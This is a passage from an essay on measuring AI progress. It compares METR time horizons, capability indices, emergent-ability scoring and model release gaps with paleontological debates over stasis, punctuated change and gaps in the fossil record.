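Measured in hours, those ten weeks brought more progress than the previous seven years, but measured in doublings, they brought a tenth as much. A forecaster who had extended the earlier hours in a straight line would have reported an enormous discontinuity, while one who worked in doublings would have seen a fast but much less startling step.

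The claim about hours is also fragile. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, which is wide because METR's suite had few tasks long enough to test the model properly. Alexander Barry showed in an analysis for METR (2026) that the estimate also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. When he changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed data showed better performance than the real data.

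METR's curve assigns almost no probability to failure on a very easy task, so a few such failures make the fitted curve shallower, and it crosses 50% at a longer task length. Without them, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% sooner. If the true horizon is nine hours and Opus 4.5's is still five, the upgrade added four hours, which is now less than all earlier progress instead of more. In doublings, the step shrinks by about a third, from 1.3 to about 0.85.

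### Are the units equal?

On an interval scale, one unit means the same amount everywhere. A rise of ten degrees Celsius is the same change in temperature whether it starts at 0 or at 50. Without such a scale for AI ability, nobody can say whether ability rose more this year than last, and there are good reasons to doubt that any current measure is an interval scale.

Hours look the least promising. When Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors some issues from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The staff knew the code, but few people would call them 5 to 18 times as able. A moderate advantage in knowledge or skill can reduce working time by a large factor. If that holds for tasks in general, hours exaggerate differences in ability, which is an argument for using the logarithm of hours instead.

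But equal multiples of time may not be equal gains either. METR assumes that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian fit a curve instead, and it predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than METR's line did. The curve is nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model series with steadily rising ability would cross the flat region quickly and then appear to slow down.

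Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each model from its successes and failures, without converting it into hours. After they adjusted the zero and the unit, these scores nearly matched METR's published graph, and fit it more closely than their own improved time horizons did. By assuming a straight line, METR seems to have drawn a good graph of ability and labelled it in hours. This supports the graph's general shape on a logarithmic scale, but it does not make that scale an interval scale of ability in the wider sense. A one-unit increase in the score means only that a model's odds of passing each task rise by the same factor.

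The ECI's units depend on the choice of σ. With the usual S-curve and α at 1, rising from 27% to 88% on a benchmark takes 3.0 units, and rising from 88% to 99% takes another 2.6. The Cauchy curve, one of the alternatives Barry tried for time horizons, approaches 0% and 100% much more slowly, and on it the same two steps take 3.4 and 29 units. So the second step counts as slightly less progress than the first on the usual curve, but more than eight times as much on the Cauchy curve. This is an extreme comparison, and the ECI reduces the problem because a model near the top of one benchmark is usually near the middle of a harder one. But the method still assumes that every benchmark follows the same S-curve, apart from its position and steepness.

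People also design new benchmarks around current models, which introduces a bias. Kwa says that METR, like most benchmark developers, mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in one or two years. Kwa and colleagues had already noted that developers often pick questions because current models fail them. A paleontologist would have a similar bias if they chose which trait to measure next by looking at which ones had begun to change.

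Suppose AI companies start training their models hard on mathematics and code, and benchmark developers respond with many new tests of those skills. An index built from all the tests would then give more weight to the skills improving fastest. It could show an acceleration even if the average over a fixed set of skills rose steadily. The ECI offers little protection against this. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make it count about twice as much in the index.

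### Which claims survive a change of scale

One way to test a claim about AI progress is to check whether it holds on every scale that ranks the models in the same order, including scales that stretch some parts of the axis and squeeze others.

Claims about rank survive, and so do claims about dates. OpenAI's o1-mini was among the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. It scored 136.6 on the ECI in September 2024. According to Epoch AI's data, no model of the older kind beat that score until GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Squeezing or stretching the vertical axis cannot alter this lead of five months, because a lead is a distance along the horizontal axis. (Errors in the scores can alter it, and the ranges for these two models overlap.)

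Rescaling the vertical axis can make an acceleration disappear. Epoch AI reports that the best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by 6 points a year among non-reasoning models and by 14 points a year among reasoning models. The record-setting scores run from 126 to 138 for non-reasoning models and from 137 to 162 for reasoning models. Because these ranges barely overlap, counting each point above 137 as 6/14 of a point below it would make both groups improve at the same rate. We cannot rule out this rescaling from the ECI scores alone.

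Still, anyone who wants to explain the acceleration away by rescaling the axis has to say why the scale should shrink at just that level. The change in benchmarks is one possible reason. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found acceleration on three of four measures, all three concentrated in programming and mathematics, the skills that AI companies have trained most deliberately. The fourth, a machine-learning test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed steady progress, though it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. An uneven speed-up, with real acceleration in some skills and little in others, would produce this pattern and seems at least as likely as a pure artefact of measurement.

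Rescaling a test's scores doesn't change how models rank, but switching to a different test can. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex on the same day as Opus 4.6. In March 2026, Opus 4.6 had the longest time horizon METR had measured, while GPT-5.3 Codex scored slightly higher on the ECI, at 156.2.

The choice of scale matters much less for fossils. A trait that stays within a narrow band for two million years does so on every scale that preserves order, so a finding of stasis, unlike a finding of acceleration, doesn't depend on which of those scales is used. Fossil changes are also often small in proportion to the trait. For the shell that grows from 20 to 22 millimetres, the two halves of the change are equal in millimetres and differ by about 5% in logarithms. AI time horizons grew about 9,000-fold between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5, and over that range the choice between hours and their logarithm determines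 the shape of the curve.

### The case for measuring in hours

METR claims less for its time horizons than many of their users do. Kwa describes them as a way to turn benchmark results into an intuitive comparison with people, and he says that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work AI can automate. He has no idea whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 is 3.5 hours or 6.5. He does stand by the slope of the long-run trend, and says it hardly matters for that slope whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. Those values differ by 2.6 doublings, which would ruin a comparison of two neighbouring models but does less harm to a trend that runs through thirteen.

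On this view, the objection about interval scales is correct, but it applies to a claim that METR doesn't need to make. An hour of human work is a real unit with a real zero. "The time horizon doubled" can be true, and useful to someone planning which work to hand over, even if nobody can say how much ability a doubling represents. Toby Ord writes in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that human time provides a common measure for very different kinds of task, and he takes the strikingly clear trend as a sign that METR is measuring something real. A clear trend makes forecasts easier to test, but it doesn't identify what is growing.

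This defence depends on the human times being right, or all wrong by the same factor. If every task takes a tenth of the time that METR recorded, the whole graph moves down and the doubling time stays the same. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the errors are uneven. METR paid its testers by the hour, with bonuses for speed, and often gave them work outside their specialities. Witkin expects that specialists would be much faster than these testers on long tasks and only slightly faster on short ones.

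The tasks range from one minute to eight hours, a 480-fold range, or 8.9 doublings. If the eight-hour tasks really take specialists two hours while the one-minute tasks stay the same, the range is 120-fold, or 6.9 doublings, and a doubling time of seven months becomes nine. That correction is significant, but AI would still be improving exponentially. Some errors also work in the opposite direction. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, METR's testers spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer, which inflates the measured times for short tasks. Kwa considers the long-run doubling time fairly safe because the range is so wide, but he passes on a colleague's warning about 2025. Most of the longer tasks have no measured human times, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up that year.

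Hours are most likely to mislead at the top of the scale. Kwa finds it plausible that a fully general AI would have an infinite time horizon, since it could do any task that people can, however long. If so, the horizon must eventually grow faster than any exponential, even if the underlying ability rises steadily. Cotra describes how this might happen. Nobody can usefully divide an hour of debugging among several people, but a month-long software project splits into parts, and a project that takes years is mostly a collection of shorter ones. In the extreme case, an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could also manage a team of its own copies and keep making progress on a project of any size.

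If an AI with a time horizon of 80 hours learned to split any longer project into pieces it could handle, its time horizon would jump from 80 hours to no limit, after a gain in ability that might have looked ordinary on the ECI. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because the planning is hard. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might be a two-month task.

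## How pass-or-fail scoring turns steady improvement into a leap

Most benchmarks, including METR's, mark each answer pass or fail. A model usually has to get every part right to pass, so steady improvement can look like a leap.

Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. It completes the whole task with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance of success on each step (p) | Steps right out of ten, on average | Chance of completing all ten | Steps in a row it can complete half the time |
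|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11% | 3 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% | 7 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% | 69 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8 is the largest per-step gain in the table, but it adds only 11 points to the pass rate. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.99 is a smaller per-step gain but adds 80 points. The last column works like a time horizon, with length counted in steps. It rises tenfold between 0.9 and 0.99, while the average number of correct steps hardly changes. All the columns describe the same four models accurately.

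### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected skills that seemed to be missing from small language models and present in large ones. They called these skills emergent and concluded that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models.

They mostly plotted scores against the number of arithmetic operations used in training. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero as training grew by several orders of magnitude, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with around 10²² operations did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as many did much better. GPT-3 never beat chance on Word in Context, a test of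 word meaning, and its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause. Google's PaLM, trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, later beat chance without the redesign they had suggested.

Wei and colleagues knew the scoring might be partly responsible. For six of the tasks, they also measured cross-entropy loss, which falls as a model gives the correct answer a higher probability. The loss was already improving among small models whose scores were flat. But they could not use it to predict the model size at which scores would jump, and some of the leaps came on multiple-choice questions, which don't require getting a long answer exactly right.

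Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the choice of score had created many of these leaps. They asked four GPT-3 models of different sizes to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they marked each whole answer right or wrong, the ability to give correct answers of four or five digits appeared suddenly. They then rescored the same answers by counting how many tokens (here, roughly, digits) would have to change to correct each one. On that score, the models improved steadily with size.

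The small models scored zero partly because the tests were short. A model that passes 0.1% of the time will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times in ten. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more questions, every model scored above chance, even when only fully correct answers counted.

They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed there appeared under two scores, exact match and multiple choice. On tasks where Google's LaMDA models had leapt under multiple-choice scoring, the leaps disappeared under the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the squared gap between 1 and the probability the model gave to the right answer. They even produced leaps in image-recognition networks by counting a success only when a network classified every picture in a set correctly.

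The re-marked arithmetic is the best of this evidence because only the marking changed. The 92% figure is weaker than it looks, because if most tasks use those two scores, most leaps will appear under them whatever the cause. Another part of the BIG-Bench analysis used an "emergence score", which divides the range of a set of results by the size of a typical step. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, objects that four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get only 8.5, too low to count as emergent, even though the last step is plainly a leap.

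Schaeffer and colleagues left open the possibility that language models have emergent abilities, and some leaps still appear when the scoring changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested partly trained models on MMLU and a similar exam, C-Eval, using the Brier score and the probability of the correct choice. Both measures still began to improve only after the models' general training loss had fallen below a certain level.

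### When only the whole answer counts

Wei replied in the blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that people who ask for 15 + 23 want 38. Perhaps 37 is closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit does little to show whether a model can add. Getting the whole answer right matters more when the stakes are higher. A proof with a false step that nobody can repair proves nothing, and a burglar who gets past nine locks out of ten still hasn't reached the safe. If the ten-step task is a break-in, a rise in the success rate from 11% to 90% is a real change in what the model can do, even if p rose smoothly.

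The value of p at which a model becomes dangerous also depends on the number of attempts. A model with p at 0.5 completes all ten steps about once in a thousand tries, so an attacker who can make a thousand independent tries has a 62% chance of at least one success. The threshold is therefore much lower for that attacker than for someone who gets a single try.

Real steps are not independent either, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge about their formula. Suppose a model with p at 0.8 learns to notice when a step has failed and retry it once. Its chance of completing each step rises to 0.96, and its chance of finishing the task rises from 11% to 66%. Learning to catch mistakes could therefore cause a leap in the pass rate without any improvement in first attempts, and a forecaster who had tracked only first attempts would miss it.

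This bears on Wei's other point, that a smooth hidden quantity is valuable if it lets people predict the outcome they care about. To use it, a forecaster must measure it in advance and know how it maps to the outcome. The second requirement is hard to meet for long tasks. If a forecaster expects p to be 0.98 and it turns out to be 0.99, the pass rate is 90% instead of 82% on ten steps, and 37% instead of 13% on a hundred.

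### Extra toes

Biologists have worked with hidden quantities of this kind since 1934, when the geneticist Sewall Wright studied guinea pigs that sometimes grow an extra toe. The review *How do stochastic processes and genetic threshold effects explain incomplete penetrance* traces the threshold model to this work. In this model, each animal has a liability, a continuous quantity that many genes and the environment can affect. The toe appears if the liability is above a threshold. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, defines a pass-or-fail ability in the same way, as the probability that a model's hidden score exceeds a threshold.

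If liability follows a bell curve and the average animal is 1.3 standard deviations below the threshold, about 10% of animals have the trait. If every animal's liability rises by 2.6 standard deviations, about 90% have it. *Selective breeding modifies mef2ca mutant incomplete penetrance* reports a liability gap of 2.6 standard deviations between two strains of mutant zebrafish, one bred to grow a misplaced bone often and the other rarely. The researchers assumed the threshold model when they calculated this gap from the share of fish with the bone, so the gap can't confirm the model. The fish's family trees are better evidence, because the bone's inheritance did not fit a single gene.

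A threshold can make gradual change look like stasis interrupted by sudden change in the fossil record. *Unlocking a flexible set of phylogenetic models* (2026) applies the threshold model to comparisons between species, where the visible trait changes state each time an underlying continuous variable, the liability, crosses a fixed value. When the liability is far from that value, it can drift a long way while the fossils show stasis. When it is near the threshold, a small drift can switch the trait on, and another can switch it off again.

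Counting can also make gradual change look like a leap. Someone counting whole lens columns in Eldredge's trilobites has to record a partly reduced column as either present or absent. Counting cannot explain stasis in general, since much of the evidence for stasis comes from continuous measurements such as shell width.

Wright's guinea pigs came from inbred lines whose members were almost identical genetically, yet some had the extra toe and others did not. Wright thought differences in environment, such as an animal's position in the womb, were the main cause, but he also allowed for "irregularities in development" that people put down to chance.

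### The same recipe, a different result

Chance also affects the training of AI models. A model starts from random numbers and usually sees its training data in a random order. A number called the seed determines both. Most published curves show a single training run at each size, so readers cannot separate the effect of size from luck.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 random seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that had learned to add longer numbers and one that mostly failed. As the models got bigger, the share of successful runs rose gradually, while the most common result jumped from failure to success. By choosing which seeds to use, the researchers could draw either a smooth curve or an abrupt one from the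 same experiment.

Suppose 30% of training runs succeed at one model size and 60% at the next size up. A company that trains one model of each size has a 42% chance of seeing the smaller model fail and the larger one succeed, which looks like a leap. It has a 12% chance of seeing the reverse, which would make the larger model seem to have lost the skill.

The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the model's loss on its worst token, a continuous measure, so pass-or-fail marking did not create them. They found the same split in a language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, after resetting part of it 80 times and retraining it each time on text that included some MMLU questions. One group of copies scored near zero because it had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. The other scored at least 25%, the rate for guessing. Some of the leap on a test like MMLU may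 therefore come from learning the answer format, with no new knowledge of history or law.

Zhao and colleagues did find one abrupt change across model sizes. No run succeeded at the smallest sizes, but some succeeded once the models had three layers. Most runs succeeded only at considerably larger sizes, so someone with one run per size would probably have placed the threshold too high.

In a successor study, *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the moment of change within each training run. They used ten runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of small language models. In one task, the model had to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text. Some of the smallest models never learned to do this, while all the runs at the two largest sizes did. Larger models learned it earlier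 on average, but the timing varied from seed to seed. The probability of the right answer stayed very low and then rose sharply between two saved versions of the model, usually less than 1% of the training apart.

A probability is not an interval scale, so the steepness of that rise proves little by itself. But Baherwani and colleagues also looked inside the models and found that the rise coincided with changes in attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words a model draws on. When they copied the new attention patterns into the version saved just before the rise, that version gained most of the ability it had lacked. This is much stronger evidence of a real change than any curve of scores, just as Eldredge learned more from the eastern trilobites than he could have from the inland rocks alone. However, the largest of these models had only 410 million parameters (adjustable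 numbers), and copying a sequence is a very simple skill.

There can be a warning sign before a skill appears, even if the timing is random. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small models with identical settings and watched for a component that the copying skill depends on. The models formed the component in almost exactly the same order as they gained the skill, typically about 15% of the training run earlier. But in an artificial language where the component was useful for other reasons, it also formed in all ten models that Howe had prevented from learning the skill, so it was a false alarm in each of them.

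### Predicting large models from small ones

Training a large model is expensive, so developers would like to predict its scores from those of smaller models. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found only 18 on which scores improved smoothly and predictably as training loss fell. On the rest, scores leapt, fell, went up and down, were too noisy, or showed no trend. The pattern could also change with the set-up. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another.

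Better hidden quantities have since improved forecasts. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave models an expert's written solution and recorded how well the models predicted each word. A model that cannot solve a problem may still predict the right next step. Patel and colleagues used these records to forecast a model's later accuracy over an 18-fold increase in training compute, with about half the error of existing methods.

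In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) made the test easier until the small models could score on it. In one version, a stronger model that could see the worked solution helped to choose each word of the answer, and the researchers varied how much influence it had. They fitted one formula relating accuracy to model size and amount of help, then used it to predict a large model's accuracy without help. Using only small models that scored 2% or less unaided on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, they predicted the score of a model trained with 1,000 times as much compute as the largest of them. The model scored 25.9%, within three points of the forecast. An ordinary extrapolation from the same small models was 13 points too low. Across all the model families and tests, this method reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

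This is good evidence that a score near zero can hide predictable progress, which Wei had considered an open question. Chance still affected the results. The average error on GSM8K was 10.2 points with one seed at most model sizes, but 3.3 when van Adrichem and colleagues averaged several seeds. The method also needs a correct worked solution to every problem and a series of smaller, similarly built models. A forecaster can meet both conditions for school mathematics, but nobody has a worked solution to an unsolved problem, and few outsiders can study the small models behind a company's newest system.

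## How gaps between observations create and hide jumps

The spacing of observations can make a steady change look like a step, or a step look like a steady change. Paleontologists can sample only the periods from which sediment survives, and most AI forecasters can test only the models that companies have released. Better scoring cannot show what happened when nobody took a measurement.

### How little time a cliff contains

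A sandstone face on the Scottish mountain Liatach is about 300 metres thick and spans roughly 25 million years. Paola, Ganti and colleagues point out in *Time Not Our Time* (2018) that it contains at most a few thousand beds, each formed within minutes or a few hours. Four thousand beds at four hours each would take less than two years to form. Yet the beds all look much the same, and nothing obvious marks where in the sequence the rest of the time passed.

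Sediment settles in short episodes. A current drops a bed of sand, and then nothing may happen at that spot for a very long time, until another current adds a new bed or erodes some of the old ones. Paola and colleagues think these quiet periods account for more of the time missing from the sediment record than erosion does.

Geologists measure the completeness of a sediment record by dividing a period into equal intervals and calculating the share from which any sediment survives. That share depends on the length of the intervals, because a cliff may contain some sediment from every million years but none from most centuries.

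*Sediment accumulation rates and bias* (Clastic Detritus, 2007) explains that the obvious way to measure how fast sediment builds up is to divide its thickness by the time it took to form. In 1981, the geologist Peter Sadler compiled nearly 25,000 such rates and found that the average rate falls as the period measured gets longer, mainly because longer periods include more and longer pauses. He used this fall to estimate how complete the sediment record is. If sediment typically builds up at 1 millimetre a year over a century but at 0.1 millimetres a year over a million years, only about a tenth of the centuries left any sediment.

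For river deposits, Paola and colleagues give a curve on which the sedimentation rate is proportional to the time span it is measured over, raised to the power −0.585. If a section spans T years and is divided into slots of t years, its expected completeness, the share of slots that left some sediment, is then (t/T)^0.585. For a million-year section, this is about 26% of the 100,000-year slots, or two or three out of ten, but under 2% of the 1,000-year slots, or about 18 out of a thousand. Those 18 slots all fall within the two or three longer ones.

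By the same formula, a speciation event lasting 50,000 years has about a 17% chance of leaving any sediment in such a section, and we couldn't tell from a single surviving layer whether the change was steady. The numbers differ between environments, and most fossil shells don't come from rivers. But the formula explains why a cliff can be a good record of stasis over millions of years and a very poor record of any particular ten thousand years.

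Searching a wider area can fill gaps in the record. If a time slot counts as preserved when sediment from it survives anywhere in a basin, completeness rises towards 100% as the area grows, provided that sediment keeps arriving. Eldredge did something similar when he looked further east for the missing trilobites.

### How a gap turns a slope into a step

The effect of gaps on an evolutionary history is easier to see when the true history is known in advance. In *Identification of the mode of evolution in incomplete carbonate successions*, Hohmann, Koelewijn and colleagues (2024) therefore simulated both the animals and the rock. They simulated two tropical limestone platforms forming over 2 and 2.6 million years as sea level rose and fell. The simulated species evolved in one of three ways, and the researchers sampled 100 specimens from every metre of rock. They then assumed that equal thicknesses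 of rock represented equal lengths of time, as most studies of fossil series do.

The real time between neighbouring samples ranged from less than 1,000 years to more than 500,000. In the simulations with a steady trend, the change in a trait after t million years averaged 5t, with a standard deviation of √t. The average change was therefore 0.005 over 1,000 years, with a standard deviation of 0.03, and 2.5 over 500,000 years, with a standard deviation of 0.7. Both changes can appear between samples one metre apart, so the steady trend looks like a long period of little change interrupted by a jump.

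Without the trend, the trait follows a random walk, a path whose steps are independent and have no preferred direction. The change over the long gap then averages zero, still give or take 0.7, so chance determines whether a lineage shows a step there. A long gap doesn't create a step in a lineage in stasis, because the trait fluctuates around a fixed average and the expected difference between two samples is the same after 1,000 years as after 500,000.

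Gaps can therefore make a trend look like punctuation, but in these simulations they did not make a trend look like stasis. Small samples might have that effect. Hohmann and colleagues cite earlier simulations by Hannisdal in which every kind of evolution looked like stasis when there were too few specimens.

Completeness poorly predicted how distorted the record was. The platform with the worse distortions was slightly more complete on average, at 54% against 46%, but its longest gaps were almost four times as long. Many short gaps caused little distortion because the animals had no time to change much during any one of them.

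Hohmann and colleagues also ran standard statistical tests to distinguish between stasis, a random walk and a trend, and the gaps hardly affected the results. However, none of the three options included a jump, so these tests could not show whether gaps create false jumps.

Even without a gap, slow sedimentation can make gradual change look like a burst. Malmgren, Berggren and Lohmann reported that a lineage of foraminifera, single-celled sea creatures with shells, changed unusually fast over about 600,000 years. MacLeod later re-dated the rock and found that sediment had built up unusually slowly during that interval, which packed more change into less rock. On the corrected dates, the change was gradual.

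False jumps should line up with gaps or thin layers, and so with the events that cause them, such as falls in sea level. Hohmann and colleagues suggest using this to tell false jumps from real ones. The test cannot be decisive, because a fall in sea level also changes where animals can live, so it might interrupt the build-up of sediment and cause real evolution at the same time.

### How mixing turns a step into a slope

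Fossils from one layer can differ in age. Burrowing animals stir the sea floor, and where sediment builds up slowly, shells thousands of years apart in age can end up side by side. Paleontologists call this time-averaging.

Suppose the average width of a species' shells jumps from 20 to 22 millimetres. If old and new shells then mix, so that successive layers contain 25%, 50% and 75% new shells, the average widths in those layers are 20.5, 21 and 21.5 millimetres. A plot of these averages shows a gradual increase, even though the living population changed abruptly.

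The spread of the measurements can reveal the mixing. In the half-and-half layer, the standard deviation is 1.4 millimetres, whereas a population that changed gradually could have kept a standard deviation of one. A histogram would not be enough to distinguish the two cases, because two bell curves this close together merge into one broad hump. Measuring several traits on each animal works better, since a mixed layer contains animals of the old and new types but few in between.

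AI researchers blur jumps in the same way when they average scores over a period. If models score 10 until the end of June and 40 from July, and a similar number come out in each half of the year, the averages for the year before, that year and the year after are 10, 25 and 40, which makes a single jump look like two years of equal progress.

### Fish that lost their armour

Some lakes leave a far better record than rivers or seas. In a mine near Fernley, Nevada, the rock is made of microscopic algae that settled on a lake floor about ten million years ago, forming one light and one dark band each year. One millimetre represents about 30 years, according to Stuart's *Genetics of Miocene Threespine Stickleback evolution*. The rock is full of fossil sticklebacks, small fish that still live in many lakes and have spines on their backs and a bony pelvis that serves as armour.

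Researchers have sampled the same quarry bed at three spacings, which Siddiqui, Swank and colleagues (2024) describe in *Inferring the evolution of reproductive isolation in a lineage of fossil threespine*:

| Series | Spacing of samples | Period covered |
|---|---|---|
| D | about 5,000 years | 108,000 years |
| K | about 1,000 years | 16,400 years |
| L | nearly continuous | 21,000 years |

For the first 92,000 years, the fish had little armour. Then heavily armoured fish replaced them within 125 years, a span recorded in about four millimetres of rock. Over the next 16,000 years, the newcomers lost much of their armour, and 12 of the 16 measured traits decreased significantly in size or number.

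Hunt, Bell and Travis (2008), in *Evolution Toward a New Adaptive Optimum*, studied that loss in three traits. For all three, random drift fitted the data much worse than a model in which natural selection moves a population towards a new best form, quickly at first and then more slowly. The samples had a resolution of about 250 years, fine enough to follow the change. Hunt notes in *Evolutionary Patterns in Fossil Lineages* that with coarser resolution the change "would look like unsampled punctuation", meaning a burst that falls between two samples. The selection he inferred was weak, with fitness differences of 5% or less.

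Those 16,000 years would yield about 65 samples at 250-year spacing but only three at 5,000-year spacing. A collector who sampled every 20,000 years might find none of the heavily armoured fish. Because the newcomers ended up looking much like the fish they had replaced, the collector would probably report stasis, missing an extinction, an invasion and 16,000 years of evolution.

The replacement was abrupt, but it was not an evolutionary leap. One sample spans it, with 40 lightly armoured fish in the lower part and 26 heavily armoured ones above. The sample's average armour is intermediate, as in a mixed layer, but no fish in it combined a full set of spines with a reduced pelvis, or the reverse. Different genes largely control these two traits in living sticklebacks, so a single interbreeding population should have contained such combinations. In the lake's preceding 3,000 years, 16 of 441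 fish did have them, which suggests that the two forms occasionally interbred.

Siddiqui and colleagues have other evidence that the armoured fish came from nearby. A few stray armoured fish appear in much older samples, and a heavily armoured population lived 1.7 kilometres away around the time of the replacement. Rising water may have connected that part of the lake to the rest.

### Newcomers at Lake Turkana

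In 1981 Peter Williamson described fossil snails and mussels from the Lake Turkana basin in Kenya. Thirteen lineages stayed the same for long periods and then changed within roughly 5,000 to 50,000 years. The changes coincided with shifts in the lake's level. The study became one of the most celebrated examples of punctuated equilibrium because Williamson seemed to have found the intermediate forms that Eldredge and Gould had expected collectors to miss.

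Van Bocxlaer, Van Damme and Feibel re-examined the molluscs in 2008 and concluded that species moving in from elsewhere better explained the apparent bursts. Williamson had reported that the transitional shells were unusually variable and attributed this to disturbed development. A mixture of residents and newcomers would also be unusually variable, for the same reason as the half-and-half layer of shells.

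Eldredge and Gould argued that a new species usually arrives from elsewhere, so immigration alone does not count against their theory. The newcomers' arrival marks the end of a speciation event if they had recently split off from the residents, but if they were a long-established separate species, the burst doesn't show how fast either species evolved. More samples from the same spot would date the arrival more exactly, but they might not show where the newcomers had been before.

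### Steps inside a smooth curve

The sticklebacks show that closer sampling can turn an apparent step into a slope. A long experiment with the bacterium *Escherichia coli* showed the opposite. Richard Lenski and Michael Travisano started twelve populations from the same ancestor in 1988, kept them in identical conditions and reported on their first 10,000 generations in 1994. In a chapter of the National Academies' *Tempo and Mode in Evolution* (1995), they point out that even a clearly layered fossil bed covering thousands of generations would make it hard to tell selection from chance. In the laboratory, they could control the environment and compare the bacteria with their ancestors.

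The cells' average size, measured every 500 generations, rose quickly and then levelled off in a nearly smooth curve. In 1996 Santiago Elena, Vaughn Cooper and Lenski published measurements of one population taken every 100 generations over its first 3,000. These showed sudden rises separated by flat stretches.

Scientific American reports the researchers' explanation that millions of mutations occurred but very few made the bacteria much fitter, and that average cell size surged when one of those few swept through the population. Suppose the ratio of mutants to other cells grows by 10% each generation. A mutant that starts as one cell in ten million needs about 146 generations to reach a tenth of the population, during which average cell size hardly changes. It needs only about 46 more to go from a tenth to nine-tenths. Most of the rise could fit between two samples taken 100 generations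 apart.

Critics objected that the experimenters had sampled too often, and that sparser sampling would have shown gradual growth. The graph would have looked gradual, but the steps would still have happened. Sampling even more often, say every ten generations, would presumably have shown each step as a short slope, because a mutant spreads continuously.

What a series of samples looks like therefore depends on how its spacing compares with the time a change takes and the wait before the next change. Samples spaced more widely than the waits merge several steps into one trend. Samples spaced more closely than the waits, but more widely than the changes, show steps. Only samples spaced more closely than the changes show what happens inside a step. Steps alone don't establish punctuated equilibrium as a whole, since the bacteria changed in bursts without any species splitting in two.

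### AI releases as layers

AI model releases are like fossil layers in a cliff, because outsiders usually see ability only when a model is released. If ability doubles every d months and releases are g months apart, each release is 2^(g/d) times as capable as the one before. If ability doubles every four months, a company that releases a model every two months shows 1.4-fold steps, while one that releases a model once a year shows 8-fold steps, even though both are on the same trend with no discontinuity.

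Dividing each gain by the gain that the trend predicted for the same interval corrects for the length of the gap. If the trend is a doubling every four months, an eightfold gain after a year matches the prediction. The same gain after two months is 5.7 times the predicted gain and puts the new model ten months ahead of schedule.

This correction shrinks the jump of 1.3 doublings in time horizon from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. If horizons were doubling every four months, the ten weeks between the two releases account for about 0.6 of a doubling. The remaining 0.7 equals roughly three months of progress at that rate. Using the lower estimate of nine hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon, the remainder is about one month of progress, which uncertainty in the estimates could easily explain.

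On a graph of the best score so far, the line is flat between releases and vertical on release days. The flat stretches are periods without a new observation, so they are not evidence of stasis. A sloping line drawn across them is a guess about models that outsiders have not tested.

Combining several companies' releases fills gaps between observations, much as searching a whole basin for fossils fills gaps in the record from a single site. If three equally advanced companies each release a model once a year, four months apart, steady eightfold annual growth appears as eightfold steps in each company's series but twofold steps in the combined one. This helps less when one company is far ahead, because the others' models then give little evidence of what its next model can do.

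Unlike a gap in the fossil record, a gap between AI model releases may hide no intermediate forms. Every ancestor of a fossil animal lived, even if no trace of it survives, so a gap in the rock always hides a continuous line of generations. But if a company goes straight from a small training run to one eight times as effective, no finished model of intermediate ability ever exists, and the step is real even though it lies on the trend.

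Companies also choose when to release models, and they may base that choice on how much capability has improved, which is what forecasters want to measure. Suppose a company releases a new model only when it is twice as capable as the last one. Every step will then be about twofold, whether the doubling takes eight months or two. A faster pace would show up only in the release dates, so someone who compared only the sizes of the steps would miss it. Paleontologists have other problems with gaps, but not this one, because the timing of sediment deposits doesn't depend on how much animals have evolved.

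### When an ability exists, and when others find out

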